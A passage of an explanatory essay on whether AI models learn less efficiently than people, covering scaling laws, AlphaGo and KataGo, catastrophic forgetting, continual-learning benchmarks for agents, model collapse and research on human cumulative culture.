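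However, models need a lot of training data before they can learn this way. Charpentier and colleagues considered testing the BabyLM models through prompts alone, but concluded that 100 million words were too few for robust in-context learning to develop. They cite Olsson and colleagues, who found that the internal mechanisms for in-context learning appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is well over ten times the BabyLM limit, but a tiny fraction of what a leading model is trained on.

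People who think today's methods will be enough base much of their case on in-context learning. In the reply that Patel reports, they accept the figure of one-millionth but say it matters little, because developers pay for training once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. A billion-dollar training run spread over ten billion sessions would cost ten cents a session. They think it matters more how efficiently a model learns within a session, which has been improving. If a new employee needs six months to become useful, developers could just put six months of experience into the model's input. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, six months of office hours come to about two million words, not counting anything the employee saw or did.

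This is a good argument that inefficient training can be worth the money, but it doesn't show that copies learn better because they pool their lessons. The copies in Hinton's argument merge changes to their weights, and in-context learning doesn't change the weights. If 10,000 copies each pick up a different rule from their input, averaging their weights passes none of the rules on. The copies have to write the rules down for one another, as people do, or turn them into training data and learn them through the same inefficient training.

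### Connections in brains and in models

Hinton gives a different reason to doubt that machines learn inefficiently. A brain has about 100 trillion connections and a large language model has perhaps a trillion, yet the model knows far more facts than any person. He reasons that the model's learning procedure may be better than the brain's, because it fits more knowledge into a hundredth as many connections.

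The figure of one hundredth is uncertain because companies rarely publish the size of their leading models. Patel estimates that they have roughly 5 trillion weights, which would make the fraction a twentieth. It is also doubtful that a weight is comparable to a synapse, the brain's kind of connection. A finished model's weights are fixed, whereas a synapse's strength varies with its recent activity. Many synapses help a person see, walk and keep their balance, and nobody knows how many are left for the kind of fact that a chatbot can recite.

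Even if the units were comparable, Hinton's argument would concern knowledge per connection, whereas Huszár's concerns knowledge per example. The two can trade off against each other, because a network with few connections can make up for them with more data. DeepMind researchers measured this trade-off in 2022 with a family of language models that included one called Chinchilla. They found that a model's prediction error follows roughly this formula:

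error = floor + A / weights^0.34 + B / tokens^0.28

The floor is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and data, and A and B are constants. In this formula, more weights can make up for less data, so the brain might learn from fewer words simply because it has more connections. Patel used the formula to calculate how much this could explain. When developers split their computing optimally between weights and data, the middle term, for weights, is about 0.82 times as large as the last term, for data. With infinitely many weights, the middle term disappears, and the last can grow to 1.82 times its size without increasing the total error. The model then needs about 8.5 times fewer tokens, which Patel rounds to about 10.

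So adding more weights of the present kind wouldn't come close to making up a difference of thousands, let alone a million. The formula comes from one type of network and may not hold at such extremes. But if it's even roughly right, the brain must have some other advantage, such as a better starting structure, richer experience or a better way of learning. Backpropagation may pack knowledge into fewer connections, as Hinton says, and still extract less from each lesson, as Huszár says.

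### Where volume wins

Go is the strongest example of what machines can learn from a large amount of experience. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the game without human examples by playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Someone who played five games a day would need almost 2,700 years to play as many. The program then won all 100 games it played against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

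Games were easy to generate because a computer can simulate Go perfectly. It can play many at once, start each from an empty board and work out the winner from the rules. The simulation also let AlphaGo Zero learn more from each game. A program that learns only from the final result has just a win or a loss from which to judge a couple of hundred moves. Before each move, AlphaGo Zero searched through possible continuations and usually found a better move than its network had first suggested. The network then trained to suggest the better move without the search, so it could learn from every move in a game.

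In *Eric Jang*, a Dwarkesh Podcast conversation with a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, Patel and Jang contrast this with how language models learn from trial and error. A model may write more than 100,000 tokens before its answer is marked right or wrong, and the training process then has to determine which tokens helped. Developers compensate with repetition. Patel writes that a student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model attempts each one hundreds or thousands of times.

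Learning by volume can also become more efficient. Jang says KataGo, an open-source Go program from 2020, cut the computing needed to train a very strong player from scratch by a factor of 40.

Researchers later found a surprising weakness in KataGo. They trained a second program purely to beat it, and that program discovered simple, unusual ways of playing that beat KataGo repeatedly, although they would have lost to a competent amateur. In the best-known version, the attacker lets KataGo form a ring of stones and then gradually surrounds it. KataGo doesn't react to the danger until it's too late to save the ring. People studied the method and used it to beat KataGo themselves.

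Strong players don't normally play like this, so KataGo's games against itself had given it little practice against such attacks, and more games of the usual kind would have added little. A beginner learns that surrounded stones come off the board and can apply the rule to a group of any shape. KataGo seems to have learned something narrower that worked for the shapes it usually met. The attacking program also learned by playing a very large number of games, but it found the weakness only after researchers had set it to look for KataGo's mistakes.

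### Practice that nobody can replay

Most work is more like selling a house than playing Go. The result takes months, and nobody can rerun the sale with a different asking price. Patel uses the word "grindable" for tasks that a program can repeat in parallel from the same starting point. He thinks programming is more grindable than operating ordinary websites, and that this explains why AI has become good at it faster, even though a developer can check the result in both cases. A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a piece of software, but Amazon would block them if they all tried the same checkout on its site. Developers can build imitation websites for agents to practice on. This is slow, but Patel expects it to become much easier as AI gets better at programming.

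He sees no such solution for founding a company, winning a court case or running an election campaign. In the break-even formula, N is really the number of different experiences that the copies can have. A million copies studying one election still have only one result to learn from. It is also hard to tell what decided the result, because a campaign manager can't go back and try a different speech, as a Go program can with a move.

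Data efficiency matters a lot in fields where experience is scarce for people as well as machines. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* predicts that when AI first matches human researchers, its copies will outnumber them and think faster, but will generalise less well and learn less from each example. Such a system would do best where experiments are quick and cheap. Where each experiment takes a year, it would have to wait as long as human researchers do for results, and would learn less from them.

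Models in public use could partly avoid this limit, because their copies are used in many different offices and are exposed to many different results. But a copy with frozen weights loses most of the information from its work unless someone records it. Patel estimates that AI companies use 30 to 50% of their computing to run models for users, and that this currently does almost nothing to improve the models.

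## Does machine knowledge build up from one generation to the next?

Most of what a model comes across after its release never reaches its weights. Suppose a chatbot mishandles a supplier's invoices until an accountant tells it that they leave out sales tax. It handles the rest of that day's invoices correctly, but next week it repeats the mistake, and the copies that serve other accountants never receive the correction. Developers could let each copy keep adjusting its weights as it works, but they normally freeze the weights before release as a precaution. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that hostile users could otherwise train a model to be racist, and even well-meaning ones would probably make it forget its original training. Chatbots that seem to remember someone keep notes in a separate database and consult them when needed.

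In a March 2026 essay on the Korean news site OhmyNews, a writer accused Hinton of misleading the public on this point. The writer quotes him as saying that digital systems share knowledge instantly, as if there were 10,000 people and "whenever one person learned something, everybody else automatically knew it". The writer argues that ordinary listeners will conclude that copies of a model around the world learn from their users and update one another in real time. In fact, nearly all the learning takes place before a new version comes out.

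The complaint is fair for products, but Hinton's 2023 argument holds for copies that train together, which do merge what they learn. Some of the essay's technical objections are weaker. One is that copies on different chips don't produce exactly the same numbers, but the differences are tiny, and the copies can start each step from the same weights. Another is that users in one place may push a weight up while users elsewhere push it down, but training averages conflicting changes all the time. Averaging does fail when both sides are right. If one supplier's invoices leave out tax and another's include it, a model that averages the two will get both wrong.

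### Why new learning can destroy old knowledge

Developers can't simply train a released model on each day's conversations, because a network that learns one thing after another tends to lose what it learned first. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since 1989.

For example, suppose the taxi network has learned the correct daytime fares, 2 dollars a kilometre and 50 cents a minute, and the taxi company now adds a charge of 3 dollars at night. Its engineers give the network a third input, which is 1 at night and 0 by day, with a weight that starts at 0. They then train it only on a night journey of 3 kilometres and 4 minutes, which costs 11 dollars. The network at first predicts 8. Each training step changes the weights in proportion to their inputs, so the per-minute weight rises most and the night weight least. By the time the prediction reaches 11,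 the three weights are about 2.35, 0.96 and 0.12. The network now predicts the night fare correctly, but it predicts 10.88 dollars for the same journey by day, which should still cost 8.

The simplest remedy, called replay, is to mix old examples with the new ones. If the engineers alternate the night journey with the same journey by day, the daytime examples keep bringing the first two weights back down. The network settles on weights of 2, 0.5 and 3, which give the right answer for both journeys.

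Engineers can also protect the weights that matter most for old tasks. In a method that DeepMind researchers published in 2017, training tries to reduce this quantity:

loss = error on new data + λ × Σ importance × (change in weight)²

The sum runs over all the weights, and λ sets how strongly the method resists change. A weight's importance depends on how much changing it would harm performance on the old task. The night input is always 0 by day, so changing its weight can't affect daytime fares, and its importance is 0. With a large λ, training barely changes the other two weights and raises the night weight to nearly 3.

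Replay requires storing old data and processing it again, and protection leaves less freedom to learn as the number of old tasks grows. Transformer compares LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged, to a sticky note in a cookbook. A sticky note can add a new recipe, but no number of them will turn a cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

Google's researchers have tried letting different parts of a network learn at different speeds, much as the brain does. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly, while the neocortex changes gradually. Google's Titans design, from December 2024, adds a small memory module that adjusts its own weights in response to surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning, published in November 2025, extends the idea to a range of speeds, so a new fact can change the fast parts of the network without disturbing what the slow parts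 have stored.

Experts disagree about how badly large models forget. Transformer describes forgetting as being as inevitable in today's language models as in the tiny networks of the 1980s, and mentions some evidence that larger models forget more. The AI researcher Andrew Lampinen disagrees in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026). He points out that developers already train language models in several very different stages, which wouldn't work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. In wider networks, different tasks tend to change different weights and so interfere less. A network that seems to have forgotten a task has often kept most of the knowledge internally, and retraining its last layers restores its performance.

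Lampinen's point about stages is good evidence that forgetting needn't be catastrophic. But developers plan those stages, smooth the transitions between them and often limit how much the model can change from its earlier version. They have much less control over what millions of users will type. Lampinen thinks the bigger weakness is that models don't get much better at learning. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts picks up the next one faster, whereas a language model that has seen a vast number of tasks may still learn a new field inefficiently.

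### What a new generation inherits

A company can build a new model by training an old one further, so that the new model starts with the old one's weights. If the company changes the model's size or design, it usually has to start again from random weights and transfer the old model's knowledge some other way.

The fact about the supplier's invoices could be preserved in several ways. The company might keep the accountant's conversation, if the accountant's settings allow it, and include it in the next model's training data. A single mention would probably have little effect, since Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed many repetitions to store a fact reliably. Developers could instead have the old model write thousands of worked examples about invoices and train the new one on them, a form of distillation. The old model could also save a note in the accountant's files that the new one could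 read from the start. Or it could add a line to the accounting program that enters the tax automatically, so later models wouldn't need to know about the problem.

Methods also carry over. KataGo's developers published the improvements that let it learn Go with far less computing, so anyone who trains a Go program now can use them. But the improvements are recorded in papers and code rather than in any program's weights.

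New models start with more knowledge than their predecessors had, but they get much of it through records that people and companies keep, select and correct. People pass on knowledge in the same way, a process researchers call cumulative culture. The instant merging that Hinton describes happens within one generation's training and has little to do with how the next generation gets its initial knowledge.

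Some researchers want to put what an agent learns back into its weights more directly. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a service that stores an agent's attempts and uses them to update its weights in the background, with replay. On one adversarial task, this agent carried over more to later work and forgot less than an agent that relied on in-context learning. The result is promising, but the paper is very short. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field instead largely treats continual learning as a matter of managing what goes into the model's input.

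### Do agents get better with experience?

Even with frozen weights, an agent could improve by using what it remembers of earlier tasks. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests this with six sequences of problems, each with regularities that no model could know from its training. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The columns have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. An agent that remembers these details needs fewer queries for later questions. Halfway through, the researchers rename the tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

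The researchers ran each system with its memory of earlier problems and again without it. They then calculated how much of the possible improvement the memory produced:

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

Memory gave the best system about 25% of the points it could have gained. For example, an agent that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%.

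| How the system remembers | Model | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything in the input | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% |
| Claude Code, which shortens its record as it grows | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% |
| Mem0, which retrieves the ten most relevant memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% |
| Keeps everything in the input | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% |
| Keeps a notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% |
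| Keeps a notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% |

Memory helped most with forecasting sales and mapping radio transmitters that fall silent for long periods. It made almost no difference in poker or in estimating patients' survival. Agents often stuck to an early belief even after feedback had shown it to be wrong.

In Asawa and colleagues' paper, GPT-5.4 did as well with Mem0, a dedicated memory system, as it did by simply keeping everything. On the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, it did better with Mem0, gaining 22.4% against 18.9%. The paper's conclusion that keeping everything beats dedicated memory systems is therefore too strong for this model. The leaderboard still listed the same twelve systems in late November 2026, so it doesn't show how newer models would do. Snorkel AI was also still working on a human baseline, without which nobody can tell whether 25% is poor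 by human standards.

Experience is only useful if later tasks have something in common with earlier ones. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses sequences in which the solution to an early task, or the evidence gathered for it, forms part of a later one, and compares them with ordinary sequences of tasks in programming, research and language. The linked sequences revealed clear differences in how well memory designs learned new things. On the ordinary sequences and on held-out tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agent worse.

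In a November 2026 test, experience made agents faster but did not improve their final results. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents, including ones running on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, sequences of small machine-learning research problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. One version of each agent kept its files and history, while another started afresh every time. A quarter of the way through, the agents with a history led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline their lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five were still ahead.

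Giving the agents written insights from earlier tasks also changed how they started but didn't consistently improve their final results. Most of these comparisons rest on a single pair of runs. The early lead might matter much more in research where an experiment takes a month, because an agent starting from scratch couldn't catch up in half an hour.

The low scores on the *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) don't by themselves show whether agents build on what they learn. The exam has 120 tasks from fields such as finance and healthcare, each with five levels, and an agent has to pass one level to reach the next. Even with feedback and a second attempt, the best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed only 47.7% of the levels and completed only 23.3% of the tasks. An agent that learned nothing and had a steady 76% chance of passing each level it reached would do about the same, passing about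 47% of the levels and completing about 25% of the tasks. But if later levels are harder, a steady pass rate could be a sign of learning. Testing this would require comparing the scores with those of agents that forget the earlier levels.

Having some memory is usually better than having none. In one of the tests in *SCLATE* (2026), every kind of memory improved on no memory for all ten models. Sharing one memory across different kinds of work is riskier. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026), an agent repaired several kinds of faulty program and stored instructions for later use. With a separate memory for each kind, its average score was 0.063 higher than with a single shared memory and 0.055 higher than with a memory that was never updated. The shared memory was therefore slightly worse than one that was never updated, because instructions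 that helped with one kind of program could make the agent worse at repairing others.

### If copies could pool what they learn at work

Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, called the lack of continual learning a huge bottleneck, but argued that a model that overcame it could quickly become a superintelligence in effect, even if researchers made no further discoveries. This is because copies of the model would do different jobs, learn from them as people do and combine what they learned, so that one model would be learning every job in the world.

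Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, holds a similar view. According to *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era*, he imagines a system like a "superintelligent 15-year-old" that has a great capacity to learn but lacks comprehensive knowledge. If companies used such systems throughout the economy, the systems could learn thousands of skills at once and pool them.

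A million copies that each worked an eight-hour day would collect some 4,000 working years of experience daily. They would need to learn only about as well as people do, but the argument still depends on two things that nobody has demonstrated together. A copy would have to learn from a few months in a job roughly as a new employee does, and developers would have to merge the lessons of very different jobs without damaging any of them. If each copy spent a month changing its own weights, the copies' weights might differ too much to average, and the experiment by Cheng and colleagues suggests that written lessons can also interfere with one another.

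Much of what people learn at work is also confidential or local. A law firm wouldn't want its rivals to have a model containing its clients' secrets, and one office's filing rules are useless in another. Copies could more safely share general skills, such as how to negotiate, but they would then be pooling much less than everything they had learned.

Some people at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expected a solution soon. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be "not as difficult as it seems", according to the publication Transformer. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Others think companies need no special solution. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects ordinary scaling to produce something indistinguishable from how people learn. Several companies now sell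 models that accept one to two million tokens of input, and two million tokens is about 25 novels.

In his 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel doubts that longer inputs will be enough. He argues that a model can't keep enlarging its input as it learns from more users. People compress their experience rather than storing it word for word, and he thinks this helps them apply it to new cases. He also cites a remark by Amodei that a model trained on short inputs may do worse when its users supply long ones. More training on long inputs might help with that, but it wouldn't address the point about compression.

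Published research up to late November 2026 gives little support to Douglas's prediction. Asawa and colleagues, Qin and colleagues, and *Continual Learning Exam* tested only systems whose weights stayed fixed. The organisers of NeurIPS's *Workshop on Towards Test-Time Continual Learning Agents* (2026) wrote that researchers still studied the parts of the problem in isolation. Most people wouldn't call an agent satisfying if it gains a quarter of what it could from experience and finishes no better than one without any, but Douglas's word "satisfying" is vague enough that he could reply that notes and long inputs count as a solution. Companies may also have better unpublished methods.

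Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. He rejects the division between training and use altogether. "All learning is continual," he said in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He and Javed, his former student, have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulation, so whatever an agent learns is an approximation that needs constant correction. So they call synthetic data, meaning training material that programs generate, "a big mistake".

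Sutton also considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, a method he helped develop that keeps resetting a few of a network's least useful units. The main published experiments on the method addressed a different problem, networks gradually losing the ability to learn anything new, so his claim about forgetting still needs separate evidence. His objection to synthetic data is strong for work such as running a business, which no simulation captures well, but it doesn't hold for Go, where AlphaGo Zero needed only games it had generated.

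### When models learn from earlier models' output

Much of the text on the web now comes from language models, and some of it will end up in the training data of their successors. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme case of this. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write replacement text, trained the next model on that text and repeated the process. The writing got steadily worse. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits. The researchers call this decline model collapse.

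Rare things tend to disappear first. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions a certain bird. If a model writes 1,000 sentences for its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the bird. The successor then can't learn about it, and neither can any later generation.

Errors also build up in the knowledge that remains. Suppose a model estimates only the average height of a city's adults. The first generation uses the measured heights of 100 people, which gives an expected squared error of E. It then generates 100 artificial heights scattered around its estimate. If the second generation averages only the artificial heights, it keeps the first error and adds another of the same expected size, for a total of 2E. If it averages them together with the original 100, the new error is halved, which quarters its square, so the total rises only to 1.25E.

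| Generation | Squared error if each generation's data replace the last | Squared error if all data remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 E | 1 E |
| 2 | 2 E | 1.25 E |
| 5 | 5 E | 1.46 E |
| 10 | 10 E | 1.55 E |
| 100 | 100 E | 1.63 E |

In the last column, generation k adds E/k², and the total never exceeds about 1.64E. Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved a similar result for linear regression, a standard way of fitting a formula to data. In their experiments with language models and other generative models, too, performance got worse when synthetic data replaced the real data, but not when the researchers added synthetic data to the real data. Shumailov's team had also found that keeping a tenth of the original data prevented most of the damage.

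Later papers disagree about how reassuring this is. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, showed mathematically that if even a small fixed share of the training data is synthetic, adding more data can stop improving the model. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, counted eight definitions of collapse and argued that the most alarming predictions rest on unrealistic assumptions, such as throwing away all the real data. These results are compatible, because a model can avoid a runaway decline and still get no benefit from more text.

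Models can avoid collapse without accumulating knowledge. In the height example, the tenth generation is less accurate than the first, even with all the data kept. Measuring ten times as many real people would have cut the squared error to a tenth, but made-up heights contain no new information about the city. Synthetic data can add knowledge when something outside the model checks them, as in Go or mathematics. Somebody who corrects a model's draft before publishing it also adds information. Unchecked text mostly repeats what the earlier model contained, including its mistakes.

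### Many models, similar answers

The models of one generation may also resemble one another too closely. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave language models open-ended requests, which have many good answers. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, most answers compared time to a river, and the other main group compared it to a weaver. Individual models repeated themselves, and models from different companies often produced similar ideas and even similar phrases.

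Nobody has established exactly why models from different companies give similar answers. The companies train on much of the same web text and use similar methods to make their models helpful, and some may train on the output of one another's models. The similarity does no harm when a question has one correct answer, but it is a problem in research or design, where people want to try different approaches. It also makes agreement between models weaker evidence that they are right.

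Shared habits also limit what copies of a machine can gain by pooling what they learn. A thousand copies working in different offices will come across different facts even if their habits are the same. But if the copies choose their own experiments and most choose the same one, together they will learn little more than a single copy would, and the next generation will have little more to train on. Developers can counter this by giving the copies different instructions or starting points, if they notice the repetition.

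## Did humans get ahead through cleverness or through accumulated knowledge?

People and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived about 6 million years ago. Chimpanzees still live in African forests, while people have spread over every continent and visited the Moon. If people got ahead mainly through individual intelligence, copies of a model that pool their knowledge may be improving at something of secondary importance. But if people got ahead mainly through knowledge built up over thousands of generations, a machine that accumulates knowledge much faster might overtake them even if it starts out no cleverer than they are.

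### Cumulative culture

Chimpanzees also learn from one another, for example how to crack nuts with stones. Culture becomes cumulative when improvements build on earlier ones, which researchers call the ratchet effect. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* describes how people keep, combine and add to useful changes over generations, until they have technologies that no single person could have created. Researchers disagree about whether cumulative culture is unique to humans. *Cumulative culture in nonhumans* argues that the monkeys of Koshima, in Japan, have gradually improved their ways of handling sweet potatoes and wheat.

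Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, argues that people depend on this inherited know-how far more than they realise. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people lived on fish and a fern called nardoo. Burke and Wills gathered nardoo too but didn't know how to prepare it properly, and both died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

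Henrich also uses the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* explains that soaking and toasting make it edible, but that amounts of cyanide too small to taste can still do serious harm over the years. A cook who copied the whole recipe without asking why would do better than a clever one who skipped a step, found that the manioc still tasted fine and slowly poisoned her family.

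These cases show that a few months of clever thinking can't replace local knowledge, but they don't show where that knowledge came from. The first person to soak manioc may have had a good reason for doing so.

### Toddlers, chimpanzees and orangutans

If people's advantage is mostly cultural, a child who hasn't yet absorbed much culture should handle physical problems about as well as an ape. *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition*, by Herrmann, Call and colleagues, tested this in 2007. The researchers gave the same five hours of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps*. The apes were 3 to 21 years old and the children about two and a half. Some tests were physical, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, and others social, such as following someone's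 gaze.

The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tests, but the children did much better than both kinds of ape on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people have special skills for learning from others, rather than simply more general intelligence than apes. These skills appear before children can read or go to school.

Later results make the tie between children and chimpanzees on physical tests less informative. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. If the tests barely distinguish chimpanzees from baboons, they may also miss real differences between chimpanzees and children.

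The toddlers' brains also had years of growth left, while most of the chimpanzees were much further along. So the study is good evidence that people have an early talent for learning from others, but it can't show how well an adult would reason without culture. Testing that would require raising a child without culture, which nobody could ethically do.

### Improving a wheel without understanding it

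In an experiment in Lille, published in 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether knowledge can accumulate without understanding improving. They asked students to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible arrangements. Weights near the hub let the wheel spin up faster, and weights off-centre in the right direction give it a better start.

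The students worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts, and everyone after the first saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Afterwards, they predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster.

Across 14 chains, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first student to 145.7 for the fifth, close to the maximum of about 154. The average understanding score was 4.60 out of 10 for the first student and 4.47 for the fifth.

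Results can improve as people pass them on, even if nobody understands them. Suppose a machine has thousands of settings, and each pays a random sum between 0 and 100 pence, so there is no pattern to understand. The best of five random settings will pay 83 pence on average. If five people in turn try five settings each and pass on the best so far, the last will end up with about 96 pence.

In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory for the next person. This did not make the wheels faster. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only 6 got one that mentioned both factors that matter. Those who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, perhaps because they stopped trying wheels that would have helped them learn about the other factor.

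François Osiurak, a psychologist in Lyon, and his colleagues suspected that the test of understanding was flawed. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, their account of the dispute, they point out that one of the test's three answers, "no difference", was always wrong. Students who expected each answer to be correct equally often would choose "no difference" about a third of the time, so they could score no more than about 6.7 out of 10. That could have hidden some of what they had learned.

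In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) built their own wheel and removed the third answer. This time, understanding rose along with speed. They concluded that people improve technology partly through technical reasoning, the ability to work out how physical things behave.

A third team, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), criticised the test for a different reason in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. They ran 18 chains with 90 people in Gothenburg. People's scores for comparing wheels were unrelated to the speed of the wheels they built. But their written theories improved over the first four generations, and people with better theories tended to build faster wheels. The team argues that the test missed what participants had learned because they had practised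 building wheels, not comparing them. The criticism is fair, but someone who inherits a fast wheel can write a decent theory just by describing it.

All three experiments measured whether understanding rises along with performance, which can't settle whether understanding is needed for performance to improve. In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex varied what participants could understand about the task. One group adjusted a wheel on a screen and watched it roll. A second group moved four sliders and was paid exactly what the matching wheel would have paid, but knew nothing about a wheel. For a third group, the researchers shuffled the payments at random among the settings, so reasoning could not help. The first experiment had 450 participants. In a second experiment, another 450 had to make a lopsided wheel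 roll as slowly as possible.

| Group | Average gain per generation, first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Visible wheel | 1.2 pence | 0.7 pence |
| Sliders with the wheel's payments | 1.6 pence | 1.0 pence |
| Sliders with shuffled payments | 1.3 pence | 1.0 pence |

Payments rose in every group, so copying and luck can produce improvement on their own. Seeing the wheel made no difference to performance, which counts against Osiurak's emphasis on specifically physical reasoning.

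Even so, having a pattern to discover raised payments by about 11 pence in the first experiment. Part of that gain was accidental, because people like symmetrical settings and symmetrical wheels of that kind happen to roll well. The second experiment removed this advantage, and the pattern was still worth 3.9 pence, as much as copying alone gained in four generations. Most of the benefit came early, apparently because reasoning helped people find a promising region of the possible settings.

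### The cognitive niche and the cultural niche

The wheel experiments are part of a broader dispute about how people came to live almost everywhere. In 2010 the psychologist Steven Pinker defended the idea that humans evolved to fill a "cognitive niche". *Psychedelics, Sociality, and Human Evolution* describes this as the view that people adapt to new environments mainly by using their intelligence to improvise solutions. A hunter, for example, works out where an animal will run and sets a trap there. Pinker also gave language and cooperation important roles, since a good idea is more useful when people can share it.

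Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Henrich replied in 2011 that humans occupy a "cultural niche". They argued that no individual, however good at improvising, is clever enough to work out how to live in the Arctic. People can live there because they copy successful neighbours and inherit many small improvements. According to *Through Time and Across Traits*, they see the key human adaptation as accurate social learning, which lets a population build up local knowledge that nobody could invent alone.

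The two sides disagree most about whether people need to understand what they copy. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* grants that a recipe, such as one for preparing manioc, can work without anyone knowing why, but argues that copying without understanding fails when conditions change. If the usual wood for a tool runs out, a maker who knows why it was used can choose a good substitute. *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach* used brain imaging and found that areas associated with reasoning about tools are also active when people watch someone else make one. Copying may therefore involve more reasoning than it appears to, although activity in these areas doesn't prove that copying depends on them.

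The evidence best fits a mixture of the two. Accumulated knowledge explains why an ordinary person today can do things that no genius could have done 50,000 years ago, when human brains were about as large as they are now. It doesn't explain as well why people began to accumulate knowledge and chimpanzees didn't. A chimpanzee raised with access to human knowledge wouldn't become an engineer. People needed unusual mental abilities before they could use what others knew.

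### Do larger populations accumulate more?

Hinton's argument depends on the number of copies, because a thousand copies can take in more than one copy can. Henrich made a similar argument about people in 2004. He argued that Tasmanians lost skills after rising seas cut them off from the Australian mainland thousands of years ago, because too few people were left to keep those skills up.

In his model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. Most fall short, but a few get lucky or have a good idea and do better. The average skill then changes by this amount per generation:

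change = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

N is the number of learners and ln is the natural logarithm. α measures how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β measures how much the copies vary. If α is six times β, a population of more than about 230 will get better at the skill. If the skill is harder to copy, so that α is eight times β, the population has to exceed about 1,700. An island with 500 people would get better at the first skill and gradually lose the second.

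Krist Vaesen and other critics disputed this account in 2016. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites a review of the archaeological record, which found that the Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but later made more complex things, including canoes and clothes. The review also found no support for the population hypothesis among other hunter-gatherers.

Farmers and herders may be different. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, compared 40 such groups and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools, and more complex ones. But larger populations may simply need more tools, so this correlation can't show that Henrich's mechanism is responsible. The models' results also depend on their assumptions. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic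 Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population size matters much less if complexity depends on how the parts of a technology interact.

Having more people to learn from can even hinder improvement. *Increasing population size* reports an experiment in which people made paper planes after seeing the planes of one, two or four earlier participants. Those who saw more planes had better ones to copy, but only the people who saw one participant's planes improved over the generations. The others may have had too much to remember. Even the group that improved did no better than people who practised alone.

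How people are connected may matter as much as how many there are. Migliano and Vinicius (2022) argue in *The origins of human cumulative culture* that culture began to accumulate because hunter-gatherers lived in small camps and moved often between them. People in separate camps can try different things instead of all copying the same expert from the start, and visitors carry what works from one camp to another.

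### Are language models more like libraries than minds?

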